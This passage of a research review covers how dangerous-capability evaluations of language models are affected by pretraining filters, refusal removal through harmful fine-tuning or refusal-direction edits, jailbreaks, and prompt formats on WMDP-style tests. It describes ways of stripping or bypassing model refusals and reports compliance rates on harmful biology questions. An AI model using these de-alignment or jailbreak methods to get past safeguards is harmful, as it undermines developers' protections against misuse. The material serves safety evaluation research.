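O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by training them on specialist biology text for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this far better than models that had learned the biology in pretraining and then received a post-training safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's hidden states when it processes hazardous material. According to the researchers, post-training safeguards had previously failed within several hundred steps of further training, and often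 sooner.

A gentler test separates missing knowledge from suppressed knowledge more clearly. When the team continued training the models on Wikipedia text unrelated to hazardous biology, the circuit-breaking models soon recovered their biology scores, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. Because unrelated text can't supply facts a model never learned, it can only restore scores by undoing a safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues report the same design and main results in the peer-reviewed version, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

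The extra 305 million tokens added little knowledge, but they are only about 0.06% of the 550 billion in pretraining, so the experiment doesn't rule out that more training could add knowledge. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, makes a similar distinction for skills, based on earlier controlled experiments. A model pretrained only on error-free mathematics couldn't learn to correct errors from ordinary fine-tuning. It learned only when fine-tuning lasted about as long as pretraining, which Allen-Zhu regards as continued pretraining. An adversary with enough computing power and the right documents could continue pretraining this way. Larger models may also learn new facts from fewer repetitions than a 6.9-billion-parameter model does.

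A higher score after fine-tuning doesn't always mean that a model has gained new knowledge. In one failed experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained models on biology texts that another language model had deliberately rewritten to be wrong, hoping that false beliefs would make the models harder to teach. Instead, fine-tuning on these texts often raised the filtered models' scores. Because the false texts couldn't have taught the right answers, the team suspects that they made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit clues in the test questions. Post-training on general biology could raise a WMDP score in the same way.

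Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. A filtered model with a search tool can therefore still help with a subject it knows nothing about, although they point out that a person could then use the search tool directly.

gpt-oss looks like a counterexample. Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of its pretraining text and roughly halved several biology-related datasets. They expected this to make gpt-oss worse at biology than o4-mini, an OpenAI model that scores about the same on general tests and kept the full biology datasets. For a fair comparison, they gave o4-mini the same kind of non-refusal training as gpt-oss. The two models still performed about equally on biology, so the cut had no visible effect.

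Wallace and colleagues infer that an adversary may not gain much from putting biology text back into gpt-oss. Their comparison supports this only weakly because it sets gpt-oss against o4-mini, a separately developed model, rather than against a copy of gpt-oss that differs only in its biology text. If gpt-oss was better at biology for some other reason, that could have hidden a loss from removing the text. They also acknowledge that many harmful capabilities depend more on world knowledge than on reasoning, and that restoring the filtered documents might improve the model more than their own additional training did.

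### Rare facts

Many hazardous details are rare in training text, perhaps appearing in only a few specialist papers. This helps reconcile the two filtering results. If a developer keeps each biology document with a probability of one half, a fact that appears in ten documents will vanish completely about once in a thousand cases, a fact in two documents a quarter of the time, and a fact in one document half of the time. Cutting the biology text in half could therefore remove many of the rarest facts while leaving scores on well-documented biology almost unchanged. The gpt-oss comparison is poor evidence about the rarest facts. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist, in contrast, removes most documents on a subject at once, so it affects well-known facts as well as obscure ones.

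How much post-training reduces a model's recall of a fact may also depend on how rare the fact is. Khalil and Mourad compared the base version of Gemma 3 27B, prompted by completion, with the best system they could build around its chat version. The two scored almost the same on which countries border a given country (0.958 for base, 0.946 for chat), but on the seating capacity of venues the chat model scored 0.160, about half the base model's 0.316. Thousands of texts mention which countries border France, but few give the capacity of a particular small stadium. The two systems differed in prompt format as well as weights, and an exact number is harder to produce than a country's name, so rarity is only one possible explanation. If rarity is the cause, post-training would affect recall of a quantity from an obscure paper more like recall of a stadium's capacity than of a border.

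Both models may be unable to retrieve some rare facts. Allen-Zhu cites earlier experiments in which a model could reliably retrieve a fact only if the pretraining text stated it in several different ways, and later training couldn't fix this. Developers now use language models to rephrase web pages before pretraining, partly for this reason. A hazardous detail that appears in one paper, in one wording, could leave a trace in the weights but still be irretrievable, whether by few-shot prompting the base model or by asking the de-aligned chat model. Rephrasing the pretraining text could make the same detail retrievable without adding new information.

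A de-aligned model starts from the chat model's weights, so it inherits any loss of recall caused by the developer's tuning, unless removing refusals happens to restore some of it. In a family like Gemma 3, the base model could be the better source of an exact, obscure fact, even if the de-aligned model is more useful for everything else. WMDP would probably not reveal this because its multiple-choice questions include the correct answer among the options. Open-ended questions would, particularly if the evaluator draws many samples from both models and records whether the correct answer ever appears. When a developer releases only the chat model, outsiders can't make that comparison and may be unable to tell whether tuning suppressed a fact or pretraining never supplied it.

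## What removing refusals costs in competence

The two main ways a chat model can lose its refusals are further fine-tuning and a direct edit to the weights that suppresses an internal signal behind refusal. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when nobody intends it. It also changes how the model writes, because the model picks up the style of its new training examples. A direct edit uses no new examples and tends to leave the model's other behaviour closer to the original.

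Either method could damage knowledge or reasoning, which would lower D, the de-aligned model's score, and hide part of what post-training had added.

### The Safety Gap study

The broadest measurements come from Dombrowski and colleagues, who removed refusals from 11 chat models, six from Meta's Llama 3 family (1 to 405 billion parameters) and five from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family (0.5 to 72 billion). They made 42 modified versions, 33 by fine-tuning and 9 by editing. Some of the fine-tuning used harmful requests with compliant answers. The rest used only harmless answers, to imitate a company that accidentally removes refusals while adapting an open model for ordinary purposes.

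The team gave every version three tests. The first was WMDP with likelihood scoring, under which a refusal can't lower the score. The second was a set of openly harmful questions, 283 of them about biological weapons, and a language model judged whether each response complied. The third was 100 harmless trivia questions, for which Claude 3.5 Haiku rated the quality of the answers but not their truth. The table shows three of the models, with every figure a percentage:

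| Model | Version | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | Compliance, biology | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 73 | 46 | 0 | 93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Edited | 74 | 46 | 98 | 92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuned, harmful examples | 73 | 44 | 73 | 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Original | 84 | 63 | 21 | 97 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Edited | 84 | 64 | 98 | 97 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Fine-tuned, harmful examples | 84 | 62 | 92 | 89 |
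| Qwen 2.5 72B | Fine-tuned, larger harmless set | 80 | 54 | 94 | 84 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Original | 85 | 62 | 3 | 97 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Fine-tuned, harmful examples | 85 | 62 | 80 | 92 |

WMDP accuracy depends far more on a model's size than on whether it still refuses. In biology, accuracy rises from 57% for the smallest Llama to 85% for the largest, while 34 of the 42 modified versions scored within a point of their originals. None of the nine edited models' scores changed by more than 2 points in any of the three WMDP subjects.

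The clearest exceptions came from training on the larger set of harmless examples, which lowered cybersecurity scores by 8 points for Qwen 2.5 32B and 9 points for Qwen 2.5 72B. Sampling error on 1,987 questions can't explain drops that large. Both models lost only a point after a shorter run on harmful examples, so the damage probably came from the amount or content of the new training rather than the loss of refusals itself.

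Compliance changed much more. Four of the six original Llama models complied with 3% or fewer of the harmful biology questions, but Llama 3.3 70B complied with 18% and Llama 3.1 70B with 39%. The original Qwen models complied with 20% to 75%. Dombrowski and colleagues write that compliance reached 95% after refusal removal, although their tables show 98% or more for six of the nine edited models. Fine-tuning on harmful examples removed refusals less completely in the Llama family, where compliance ended between 58% and 81%.

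The two methods differ most in answer quality. It fell in every fine-tuned model, by 10 to 30 points according to the paper's summary and by 5 to 23 according to its tables, and the larger Llama models lost less. Eight of the nine edited models stayed within 2 points of the original. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on harmful examples cut its quality rating from 93 to 70 without changing its WMDP biology score, so the model probably kept its facts and got worse at writing answers. That still matters to users, who see the written answers and not the probabilities of the letters A to D used to score WMDP.

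Dombrowski and colleagues built their software for chat models and note that it may need adapting for base models.

### Multiplying accuracy by compliance

Dombrowski and colleagues combine two of their measurements into a single figure:

effective dangerous capability = WMDP accuracy × compliance rate

The original Llama 3.1 405B scores 0.85 (accuracy) × 0.03 (compliance) ≈ 0.03 in biology. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, it scores 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The safety gap is the difference, about 0.65, and comes entirely from compliance because accuracy is the same in both cases.

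The gap for the smallest Llama is only 0.32, and the team concludes that larger models have larger gaps. Part of this trend comes from the removal method. Between the smallest and largest fine-tuned Llamas, accuracy rises by a factor of 1.5 and compliance by a factor of 1.4, so their product doubles. Nearly half of that increase comes from fine-tuning having made the larger model more compliant.

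The choice of method can reverse a ranking. The edited Llama 3.1 8B scores 0.74 × 0.98 = 0.73, while the fine-tuned 405B model scores 0.68, despite being fifty times larger and knowing more. The team couldn't make a good edited version of the 405B model, so its score probably understates what someone could get from it. The smallest Qwen complied with 74% of the harmful biology questions before modification and 51% after fine-tuning on harmful examples, so its safety gap is negative.

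The product of the compliance rate and the accuracy rate equals the share of harmful questions that a model answers correctly only if the model is as accurate on the questions it answers as it would be on those it refuses. For the fine-tuned 405B model, a violation of this assumption would matter little by itself. If the model complied with 80% of a set of questions and knew the answer to 85% of them, it would answer between 65% (0.80 + 0.85 − 1) and 80% of them correctly. The product, 68%, is near the bottom of that range.

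A bigger problem is that the metric multiplies accuracy on mostly harmless multiple-choice questions by compliance on openly harmful questions that need a written answer. A model that knew nothing and refused nothing would still score 0.25 by guessing. If the 405B model hypothetically got only 40% of the harmful questions right when it had to write the answers, its true figure would be 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.32, less than half of what the metric gives. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the product is too high if models are worse at dangerous questions than at benign ones. The metric also leaves out the drop in answer quality after fine-tuning.

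A direct test requires questions that a model refuses but an evaluator can safely grade. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) created these by training models to refuse harmless questions in subjects such as biology and mathematics. They could then bypass the refusals and check the answers against known solutions. According to Zhu and colleagues' summary of the results, fine-tuning the refusals away barely reduced accuracy.

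This supports using the metric for models whose refusals were removed by fine-tuning, at least on harmless subjects. The support is limited because Nikolić and colleagues had added these refusals themselves, and a developer's own safety training may be harder to remove without side effects.

### Newer models

In more recent tests, edited models also kept their multiple-choice recall. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, suppressed the internal signal for refusal in six Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, then gave them 1,000 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Five of the models changed by less than a percentage point. The sixth, Qwen3 32B, fell from 74.7% to 72.6%, which is within sampling error for two scores on 1,000 questions. Suppressing a random signal instead, as a control, left Qwen3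 32B at 74.8%.

MMLU may not be good at detecting damage, though. Nguyen and colleagues couldn't isolate refusal cleanly in Gemma 3 12B and concluded that the edit had also removed a good deal of harmless behaviour, but the model's MMLU score went from 71.2% to 71.3%. The models could use at most four tokens to answer, so the test couldn't detect worse writing or reasoning.

A version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B edited to remove refusals, with about 216,000 downloads, lost only 0.7 points on MMLU but far more on TruthfulQA, a set of questions for which the popular answer is wrong. There it lost 5.8 points under one scoring rule and 6.9 under another. One possible explanation is that contradicting a common belief has something in common with refusing a request, so an edit that weakens one may weaken the other. In that case the edit might make the model choose the right answer less often without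 erasing the relevant knowledge. The publisher calls the edit crude, and a more careful one might have lowered the scores less.

The losses are larger for models that write out their reasoning before answering. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) edited four open reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters and tested them on AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond and BBEH Mini (difficult reasoning puzzles). Ten of the twelve scores fell, typically by 5% to 30% of the original score, so a model that started at 70% would typically lose 3.5 to 21 points.

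Edited models also left their reasoning unfinished more often, and some got stuck in loops or produced gibberish. On prompts it had originally refused, gpt-oss-20b failed to finish 2.4% of the time before the edit, 4.1% after one variant of the edit, and 39.9% after another. Yamaguchi and colleagues ran the reasoning tests on the first variant, so unfinished answers probably account for only a small part of the losses, unless test questions cause loops much more often than harmful prompts do.

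Losing refusals doesn't have to hurt reasoning. OpenAI's helpful-only version of gpt-oss, which the company made by further training, kept its GPQA score.

### Why recall survives better than reasoning

The last two studies both include Qwen3 8B. Its MMLU score rose slightly, from 69.4% to 70.1%, after Nguyen and colleagues edited it. In the other study, all but two of the twelve scores fell, so Qwen3 8B must have scored lower on at least one of the three reasoning tests. The two teams edited the model separately, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the change in scores depends on the task as well as the model.

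Small drops in per-step accuracy compound over a long solution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an edit lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 98%. Accuracy on a one-step question falls by about 1%. On a problem that needs 20 correct steps in a row, it falls from 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82% to 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%, a relative loss of 18%. Real models sometimes notice and fix their mistakes, which reduces the effect. Zhu and colleagues offer a similar explanation for jailbreaks, but they didn't test it.

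Multiple-choice tests also hide small disturbances, because the model only has to rank the correct answer above three others. If an edit lowers the probability of the correct letter from 0.8 to 0.6, the model's score stays the same.

The third reason is that reasoning models appear to make at least part of the decision to refuse while they reason, whereas an ordinary chat model has to decide as it begins its response. Yamaguchi and colleagues sampled several chains of reasoning for each prompt, then several final answers for each chain. Answers that shared a chain agreed much more often about whether to refuse. A signal that matters throughout the reasoning is more likely to overlap with what the model needs for solving problems. The researchers suggest that refusal and general ability are partly entangled in these models, which would make refusal hard to remove without damaging the reasoning.

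Comparing an edited model with a base model is more reliable on WMDP than on GPQA, because on WMDP the edited model is usually a good substitute for the chat model it came from. On GPQA, a model that scored 75% would fall to 60% if it lost a fifth of its score. Claude models gained about 25 points on GPQA from reasoning, so a 15-point loss could hide more than half of a gain that size.

These estimates of damage to reasoning come from four fairly small models and one type of edit. A larger model might lose less, as the larger Llama models did in answer quality.

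### Accuracy under jailbreaks

A jailbreak lowers a model's accuracy because the model has to deal with the jailbreak and the question together. This drop can be far larger than the one caused by changing the weights. But a jailbreak doesn't change the weights, so the model keeps all of its competence, and its accuracy returns as soon as someone asks a question in the ordinary way.

Nikolić and colleagues tried eight ways around refusals on five sets of questions and found a consistent drop in accuracy, which they call the jailbreak tax. Zhu and colleagues describe it as a relative loss:

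jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / normal accuracy

The loss is measured against the model's accuracy before the researchers taught it to refuse. Zhu and colleagues loosely call that earlier model the "unaligned base model". On mathematics, accuracy fell by as much as 92%, which would take a model from solving 90% of the problems to solving about 7%. All of the methods got past the refusals in mathematics, so a test that measured only compliance would have counted every one as a success.

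Zhu and colleagues repeated the exercise with 28 jailbreaks on Claude models, mostly using material from experienced testers who had attacked Anthropic's safeguards. The average relative loss over five biology and science tests was 33.1% (20.4 percentage points) for Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% (7.1 points) for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort.

Many of the jailbreaks disguised the question, and weaker models often failed to work out what it was. In a sample of GPQA transcripts, how well a model recovered the question correlated strongly (r = 0.79) with how accurately it answered. Losses also grew with the amount of text the jailbreak added to the prompt.

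Recall held up better than reasoning here too. Averaged over the models, accuracy fell by 12.0% on WMDP biology and by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond. Across the five tests, the three strongest models nearly always lost more accuracy where reasoning helps more. Haiku 4.5 instead lost 26% to 35% on every test, perhaps because it often failed before it could start reasoning. Five tests are too few to confirm the pattern, which Zhu and colleagues call suggestive.

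An evaluator who tests a jailbroken chat model instead of a de-aligned one would mistakenly attribute these losses to the model. For a model like Haiku 4.5, a loss of a third could make the base model appear more knowledgeable than its chat version even if their knowledge were the same.

The averages also overstate how much protection the jailbreak tax gives a developer, because a skilled attacker would choose a jailbreak that barely reduces accuracy. The most effective one in the study reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 at maximum effort by only 2%. The averages also include many attacks that wouldn't work today, since most of the 28 jailbreaks can't get past Anthropic's current filters. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not count on a meaningful loss of capability when they argue that a model is safe to deploy.

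Longer tasks may be different. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues applied some of the jailbreaks to a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 and gave it an agentic task, in which a model carries out a series of actions on its own. The average loss was 40%. This version had no refusals to overcome, so the jailbreaks themselves probably caused most of the loss.

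## Prompt format and answer scoring

The same weights can produce very different scores when an evaluator changes the text around a question. Jailbreaks are an extreme case, but ordinary test prompts also vary, as do the rules for scoring a model's output. These choices can affect scores more than post-training does.

### One question in four forms

A harmless biology question illustrates the differences. With lettered options, it looks like this:

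```
Question: Which part of a plant cell carries out photosynthesis?
A. Nucleus
B. Mitochondrion
C. Chloroplast
D. Vacuole
Answer:
```

Likelihood scoring compares only the probabilities of the four answer letters as the next token. Suppose, for example, that the correct answer is C, and the model gives C a probability of 0.30, the other three letters a total of 0.20, and all other tokens a total of 0.50. The model is marked correct, although it would have written something other than a letter half of the time. This method treats base and chat models most equally, because neither can lose points by rambling or refusing.

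*OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, describes lettered options as unnatural for a base model, which only predicts the next token. A small base model might connect photosynthesis with chloroplasts but fail to connect chloroplasts with their option letter, C.

The evaluator can instead let the model write a reply to the same prompt and search the reply for a letter. A chat model usually writes "C" or a sentence ending in it. A base model may write "C" and then invent the next exam question, or repeat the options and never choose one. This method favours the chat model, which has learned to follow instructions such as "give only the letter".

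The open-ended form omits the answer options and gives only the question, such as "Which part of a plant cell carries out photosynthesis?" A chat model replies that it is the chloroplast. A base model might continue with another question, such as "Which part stores water?", as if it were writing a worksheet. The chat model therefore has the advantage on harmless questions, but it may refuse hazardous ones, which gives a de-aligned model the advantage.

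Few-shot completion suits the base model best. Solved examples also work without options:

```
Question: Which organ pumps blood around the body?
Answer: The heart

Question: Which molecule carries oxygen in red blood cells?
Answer: Haemoglobin

Question: Which part of a plant cell carries out photosynthesis?
Answer:
```

A base model will probably continue with "The chloroplast". A chat model can do the same, but it has to work without its usual template. This doesn't always hurt its performance, since Khalil and Mourad's chat models recalled facts about equally well with and without their templates.

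### Chat templates and answer parsing

Each developer has its own chat template, which marks the turns and often has a place for a system prompt, a set of general instructions that comes before the conversation. Some templates also insert text into the reply. When an evaluator turns off reasoning in Qwen3, for example, the template starts the reply with an empty reasoning block so that the model goes straight to its answer.

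Small differences in prompt format can distort a comparison between models. After "Answer:" in plain text, the next token is usually a letter with a space in front of it. In a chat template, the reply starts on a new line, so the letter has no space. Many models treat these as two different tokens. An evaluator who checks the wrong version ranks four unlikely tokens and may give a low score to a model that can answer correctly.

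A chat model also rarely starts a reply with a letter unless the prompt demands one. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, sampled ten open-ended answers to each WMDP question from the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Of the answers that weren't refusals, 31% began with "The" and 28% with "To". If the prompt allows that kind of reply, the probabilities of A to D at the first position are weak evidence of what the model would write. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token scores badly misrepresented the written answers of instruction-tuned models. The researchers especially doubted such scores on sensitive topics, where a model is likely to refuse.

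When a model answers in writing, software called a parser has to find its choice in the reply. If the model writes "A chloroplast carries out photosynthesis, so the answer is C," a parser that takes the first standalone capital letter will record A. A better rule is to take the last explicit statement of an answer, or the last standalone letter if there is no such statement. The evaluator must also decide what to do with replies that contain no letter. Counting them as wrong penalises the base model for the form of its replies, while dropping them can leave the two models scored on different sets of questions.

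### Format against post-training

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, compared letter scoring with cloze scoring, which ranks the full text of each answer, in 22 models. They gave base and chat versions the same prompts, with up to ten solved examples. The table shows the percentage correct on MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam, for two pairs of models:

| Model | Letters, no examples | Letters, 10 examples | Cloze, no examples | Cloze, 10 examples |
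|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 64.7 | 66.9 | 41.4 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 65.4 | 69.3 | 41.9 | 49.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, base | 76.0 | 78.8 | 42.5 | 56.5 |
| Qwen3 8B, chat | 74.1 | 77.3 | 41.4 | 55.7 |

The base and chat versions of each model differ by at most 2.3 points in any column. Llama's chat version always scores slightly higher than its base version, and Qwen's always scores slightly lower. Switching from letters to cloze lowers scores by 18 to 33 points. An evaluator who gave the base Llama the cloze version and the chat Llama the lettered one would find an apparent 24-point gain from post-training, but the difference is less than one point when both get the same format.

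On other tests, a base model can score no better than chance because of the prompt format. In HellaSwag, the task is to choose which of four endings best continues a short story. With lettered options and no examples, the base Llama scored 25.2%, about the same as guessing. With cloze scoring it got 78.5%, so it could usually identify the right ending but couldn't give the matching letter. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge with two options per question, it also scored near chance without examples (51.6%), but one solved example raised its score to 77.9%.

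A base model's failure on lettered questions can look like a large gain from post-training. Without examples, the base version of Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, scored 25.2% on lettered HellaSwag, while the chat version scored 86.3%. With cloze scoring, the base model scored 81.0% and the chat model 80.7%. Ten examples raised the base model's score on the lettered version to 82.0%, but the chat model reached 93.8%. Most of the 61-point gap therefore came from the format, although 11.8 points remained with ten examples.

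WMDP's questions look more like MMLU's than HellaSwag's. A reasonable guess is that a base model with no examples in its prompt loses a few points on WMDP when it answers by letter, and would lose far more if it had to write out its answers.

### The order of the options

Models tend to prefer some answer letters to others. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) traces this mainly to a preference for the letter itself, such as A, and partly to the option's position in the list.

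Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, measured the effect of answer order in 41 open models, some pretrained and some post-trained. They asked each question several times and rotated the options so that every answer appeared once at every letter. One question asked which type of energy a radiator gives off: heat, light, solar or electrical. Phi-3-mini, a small chat model, answered A in all four orders, so it was right only when "heat" came first. In the other three, it gave "heat" between 32% and 44% of the probability shared by the four letters, and the option at A got the rest. The model had some knowledge of the right answer, but its bias toward A outweighed it.

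Ok and colleagues call a question whose chosen answer changes with the order a flip. The accuracy when every correct answer sits at letter j is

accuracy at j = S + F × hⱼ

where S is the share of questions the model gets right in every order, F is the share that flip, and hⱼ is the model's accuracy on the flipping questions when the correct answer is at j. With invented numbers, suppose a model always gets 60% right and 25% flip. If it answers 90% of the flipping questions correctly when the answer is at A but only 30% when it is at D, its accuracy is 82.5% with every answer at A and 67.5% with every answer at D.

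In the real tests with at least three options, the gap between the best and worst letter averaged 16.7 points. For 15.4% of model pairs, the order of the options decided which model scored higher. More accurate models flipped much less often, so the problem should be smaller on WMDP biology, where strong models score above 80%, than on chemistry or cybersecurity.

Corrections only partly help. Dividing out an estimate of the model's preference for each letter cut the average range to 9.6 points but left the number of flips almost unchanged. Asking each question in two opposite orders and combining the probabilities cut the range to 8.2 points and raised accuracy by 2.8 points. It also raised the share of questions that a model got wrong in every order by 6.2 points, because some answers that had varied with the order became the same wrong answer in every order.

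If post-training has changed which answer letters a model prefers, the comparison between base and chat models can be biased even when both are given the options in the same order. Averaging over all four rotations of the options removes any benefit from the positions of the correct answers, but it takes four times as many evaluations.

Letter preference may also explain a surprising result from Lee and colleagues. They trained a classifier to choose between the lettered and cloze formats for each question, which raised the base Llama's HellaSwag score from 78.5% with cloze alone to 83.6%. But they list the index of the correct answer among the classifier's inputs. If the model always picks the same letter, a classifier with that information could use the lettered format only when that letter is correct, which is 25.2% of the time. With cloze used for the rest, the score would be about 25.2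 + 74.8 × 0.785 = 83.9%. The same calculation for PIQA gives 90.9%, and they report 91.0%. The gain probably comes more from the classifier's access to the answer than from any hidden ability of the model.

### Refusals disappear when the prompt demands a letter

Epifantsev and colleagues tested the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on all 3,668 WMDP questions, with Qwen's reasoning turned off. In the multiple-choice version, the system prompt told the model to output only a letter. For the open-ended version, they removed the answer options and reworded the 830 questions that referred to them, for example by changing "Which of the following genes" to "What genes".

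Ten open-ended answers per question were sampled from Llama and eight from Qwen, then searched for refusal phrases such as "I cannot". Ordinary likelihood scoring can't detect refusals, so on the lettered version a refusal was counted whenever the most likely token in the model's whole vocabulary was anything other than A to D.

Llama refused in 3,713 of 36,680 open-ended answers (about 10%), and Qwen in 375 of 29,344 (about 1.3%). Llama refused some questions in at least six of its ten attempts. When the prompt required a letter answer, both models almost never refused, even on those questions.

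Llama's accuracy on the lettered version was also about the same whether it never, sometimes or usually refused the open-ended version. Epifantsev and colleagues found no significant correlation between refusing and answering correctly. They could have missed a weak one, but in several subjects Llama did at least as well on the questions it usually refused. Some of its correct answers may come from clues in the options, as on the WMDP questions that models can answer from the options alone. Still, the refusals don't seem to indicate gaps in the model's knowledge.

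The lettered and open-ended prompts differed in both their instructions and their options, so the team tested the parts separately. They used 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form but answered correctly with letters, and measured the probability that its reply would start with "I", the first word of 99.5% of its refusals. With just the question, the options and "Answer:", this probability was about 0.5. With a sentence explaining that exactly one option was correct, it was between 0.34 and 0.52. An instruction to reply with only a letter reduced it to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. Three wordings of this instruction all had this effect, in either the system prompt or the user's turn, and Qwen behaved the same way.

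Lettered options alone don't prevent refusals. If an evaluator asks a chat model to explain its choice, the model may refuse a question it would have answered with a bare letter.

### Evidence from inside the models

To see when the model settles on a letter, Epifantsev and colleagues used a tuned lens, which trains a small translator for each layer to turn its hidden state into a prediction of the next token. On lettered questions, the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18 in Llama and between layers 22 and 25 in Qwen. The jump looked the same whether or not the model refused the open-ended version of the question, and the probability of a refusal stayed near zero throughout. On open-ended questions, the probability of a refusal rose gradually from about layer 11 in Llama, and rose further on questions that Llama usually refused.

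The team also measured how closely the hidden states resembled the model's internal signal for refusal. They took the average hidden state for prompts the model had refused and subtracted the average for prompts it had answered, which gives a "refusal direction". Cosine similarity compares a hidden state with that direction: it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. At layer 11 in Llama, the averages were:

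| Prompt | Similarity to the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Harmless questions | about 0.03 |
| WMDP questions with letters, usually refused when open-ended | 0.035 to 0.038 |
| The same WMDP questions, open-ended | 0.11 to 0.12 |
| Openly harmful requests | about 0.34 |

The lettered questions barely differ from harmless ones in their similarity to the refusal direction. The open-ended versions are about three times as similar to it, but still far less similar than openly harmful requests, which fits WMDP's mostly benign content. The researchers measured each prompt at a single position near its end, and the two versions had different wording before that point, so part of the gap may come from the wording. In Qwen, both kinds of prompt had similarities near zero and only 67 questions drew refusals, a result Epifantsev and colleagues call suggestive.

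To test for a causal effect, they ranked Llama's attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, by how strongly each pushed the model towards the letters A to D. They then disabled the top ten. On questions Llama usually refused in open-ended form, the probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of a refusal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling ten random heads in the same layers changed little.

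Epifantsev and colleagues conclude that choosing a letter competes with refusing, but the evidence for this is thinner than the evidence that refusals disappear. After they weakened the heads that favour letters, the correct letter was still about 13 times as likely as a refusal. The probabilities of all possible next tokens also have to add up to one, so weakening those heads must make something else more likely, even if they never acted on refusal. The comparison with random heads can't rule this out, because those heads didn't favour letters. In Qwen, the letter mostly survived the same treatment and refusals didn't return. The researchers add that the letter also persisted when the system prompt demanded one.

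### What de-alignment can add to a score

As a control, Epifantsev and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Llama's hidden states. The probability of the correct letter on WMDP hardly changed, while the model became less likely to refuse the open-ended questions it usually refused. Similarly, the letter-scored WMDP results of the models Dombrowski and colleagues edited barely changed.

Letter scoring therefore already measures an ordinary chat model's knowledge, and a de-aligned version can hardly score higher. A clearly positive removal effect would have to come from something other than refusals, such as fine-tuning that taught the model to use clues in the options. An evaluator who plans to report only lettered WMDP scores gains little from building a de-aligned model.

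When questions require written answers, the possible gain from removing refusals depends on how often the chat model refuses. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model would get 40% of the open-ended questions right if it answered all of them. If it refuses a random 10%, which was Llama's refusal rate, it scores 36%, and removing the refusals adds up to 4 points. At Qwen's rate of 1.3%, the gain is about half a point. The released gpt-oss refused to answer Gryphon Free Response, so its whole score there comes from removing the refusals. The same edit could therefore appear to add nothing, a few points or the whole score, depending on the questions and the answer format.

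### Base models refuse too

Evaluators often use a base model as a baseline that doesn't refuse. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) described base models the same way, but it found that their hidden states already resembled the refusal direction on harmful prompts and not on harmless ones. The paper inferred that safety training repurposes an existing representation.

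Du and colleagues cite later work in which base models refused some harmful instructions. One explanation is that web text collected since late 2022 contains many ChatGPT conversations, including refusals. This can't be the whole explanation, since base models from before ChatGPT have also refused. Developers may also filter unsafe text out of the pretraining data or, as the Olmo team did, add instruction data to it. Even without any of this, a base model given a harmful request followed by the word "Assistant" may predict a refusal, because that is what an assistant would plausibly say.

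Some of these early refusals were claims of ignorance, such as a short statement that the model doesn't know how to do something. They are hard to interpret, since a base model may write that sentence because it lacks the knowledge or because people on the internet often write it.

The prompt also affects how often a base model refuses. Three solved examples of short factual answers make a refusal unlikely, while a prompt that imitates a conversation makes one more likely. Post-training doesn't always make a model more likely to decline. Epifantsev and colleagues report that when Góral and colleagues (2025) offered models only wrong options, base models declined to choose one more often than post-trained models did.

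A base model is a refusal-free baseline only when the test format makes refusal impossible, as likelihood scoring does. In open-ended tests, evaluators also need to measure its compliance rate. If a base model could answer 40% of the questions but refuses a fifth of all questions at random, it scores 32%. A de-aligned model with the same knowledge and no refusals would score 40%, and evaluators could easily mistake the 8-point gap for knowledge gained in post-training.

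## What post-training adds on reasoning and tool use

On recall questions, base and chat models usually score within a few points of each other when tested in the same format, but the gap could be much wider on tests that reward long reasoning, such as GPQA Diamond. Models learn to reason this way largely through post-training, though researchers disagree about whether a base model could do the same with better prompting or sampling. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers.

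### Gains from reinforcement learning

In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, applied it to Qwen3-4B-Base, a small base model, without supervised fine-tuning first. On 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved 10.0% in a single attempt and the trained model solved 19.3%. On MATH-500, an easier set, the score rose from 71.1% to 84.4%. The trained model's answers were twice as long and used the word "Wait", which often comes before a model rechecks its work, 5.7 times each instead of 0.3.

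Writing out the reasoning can also help with questions about stored facts. Allen-Zhu cites earlier experiments in which models could recall facts but could not do simple operations on them, such as comparing two, without first writing them down. A base model that must answer with only a letter may therefore fail a question that combines two facts, even if it knows both.

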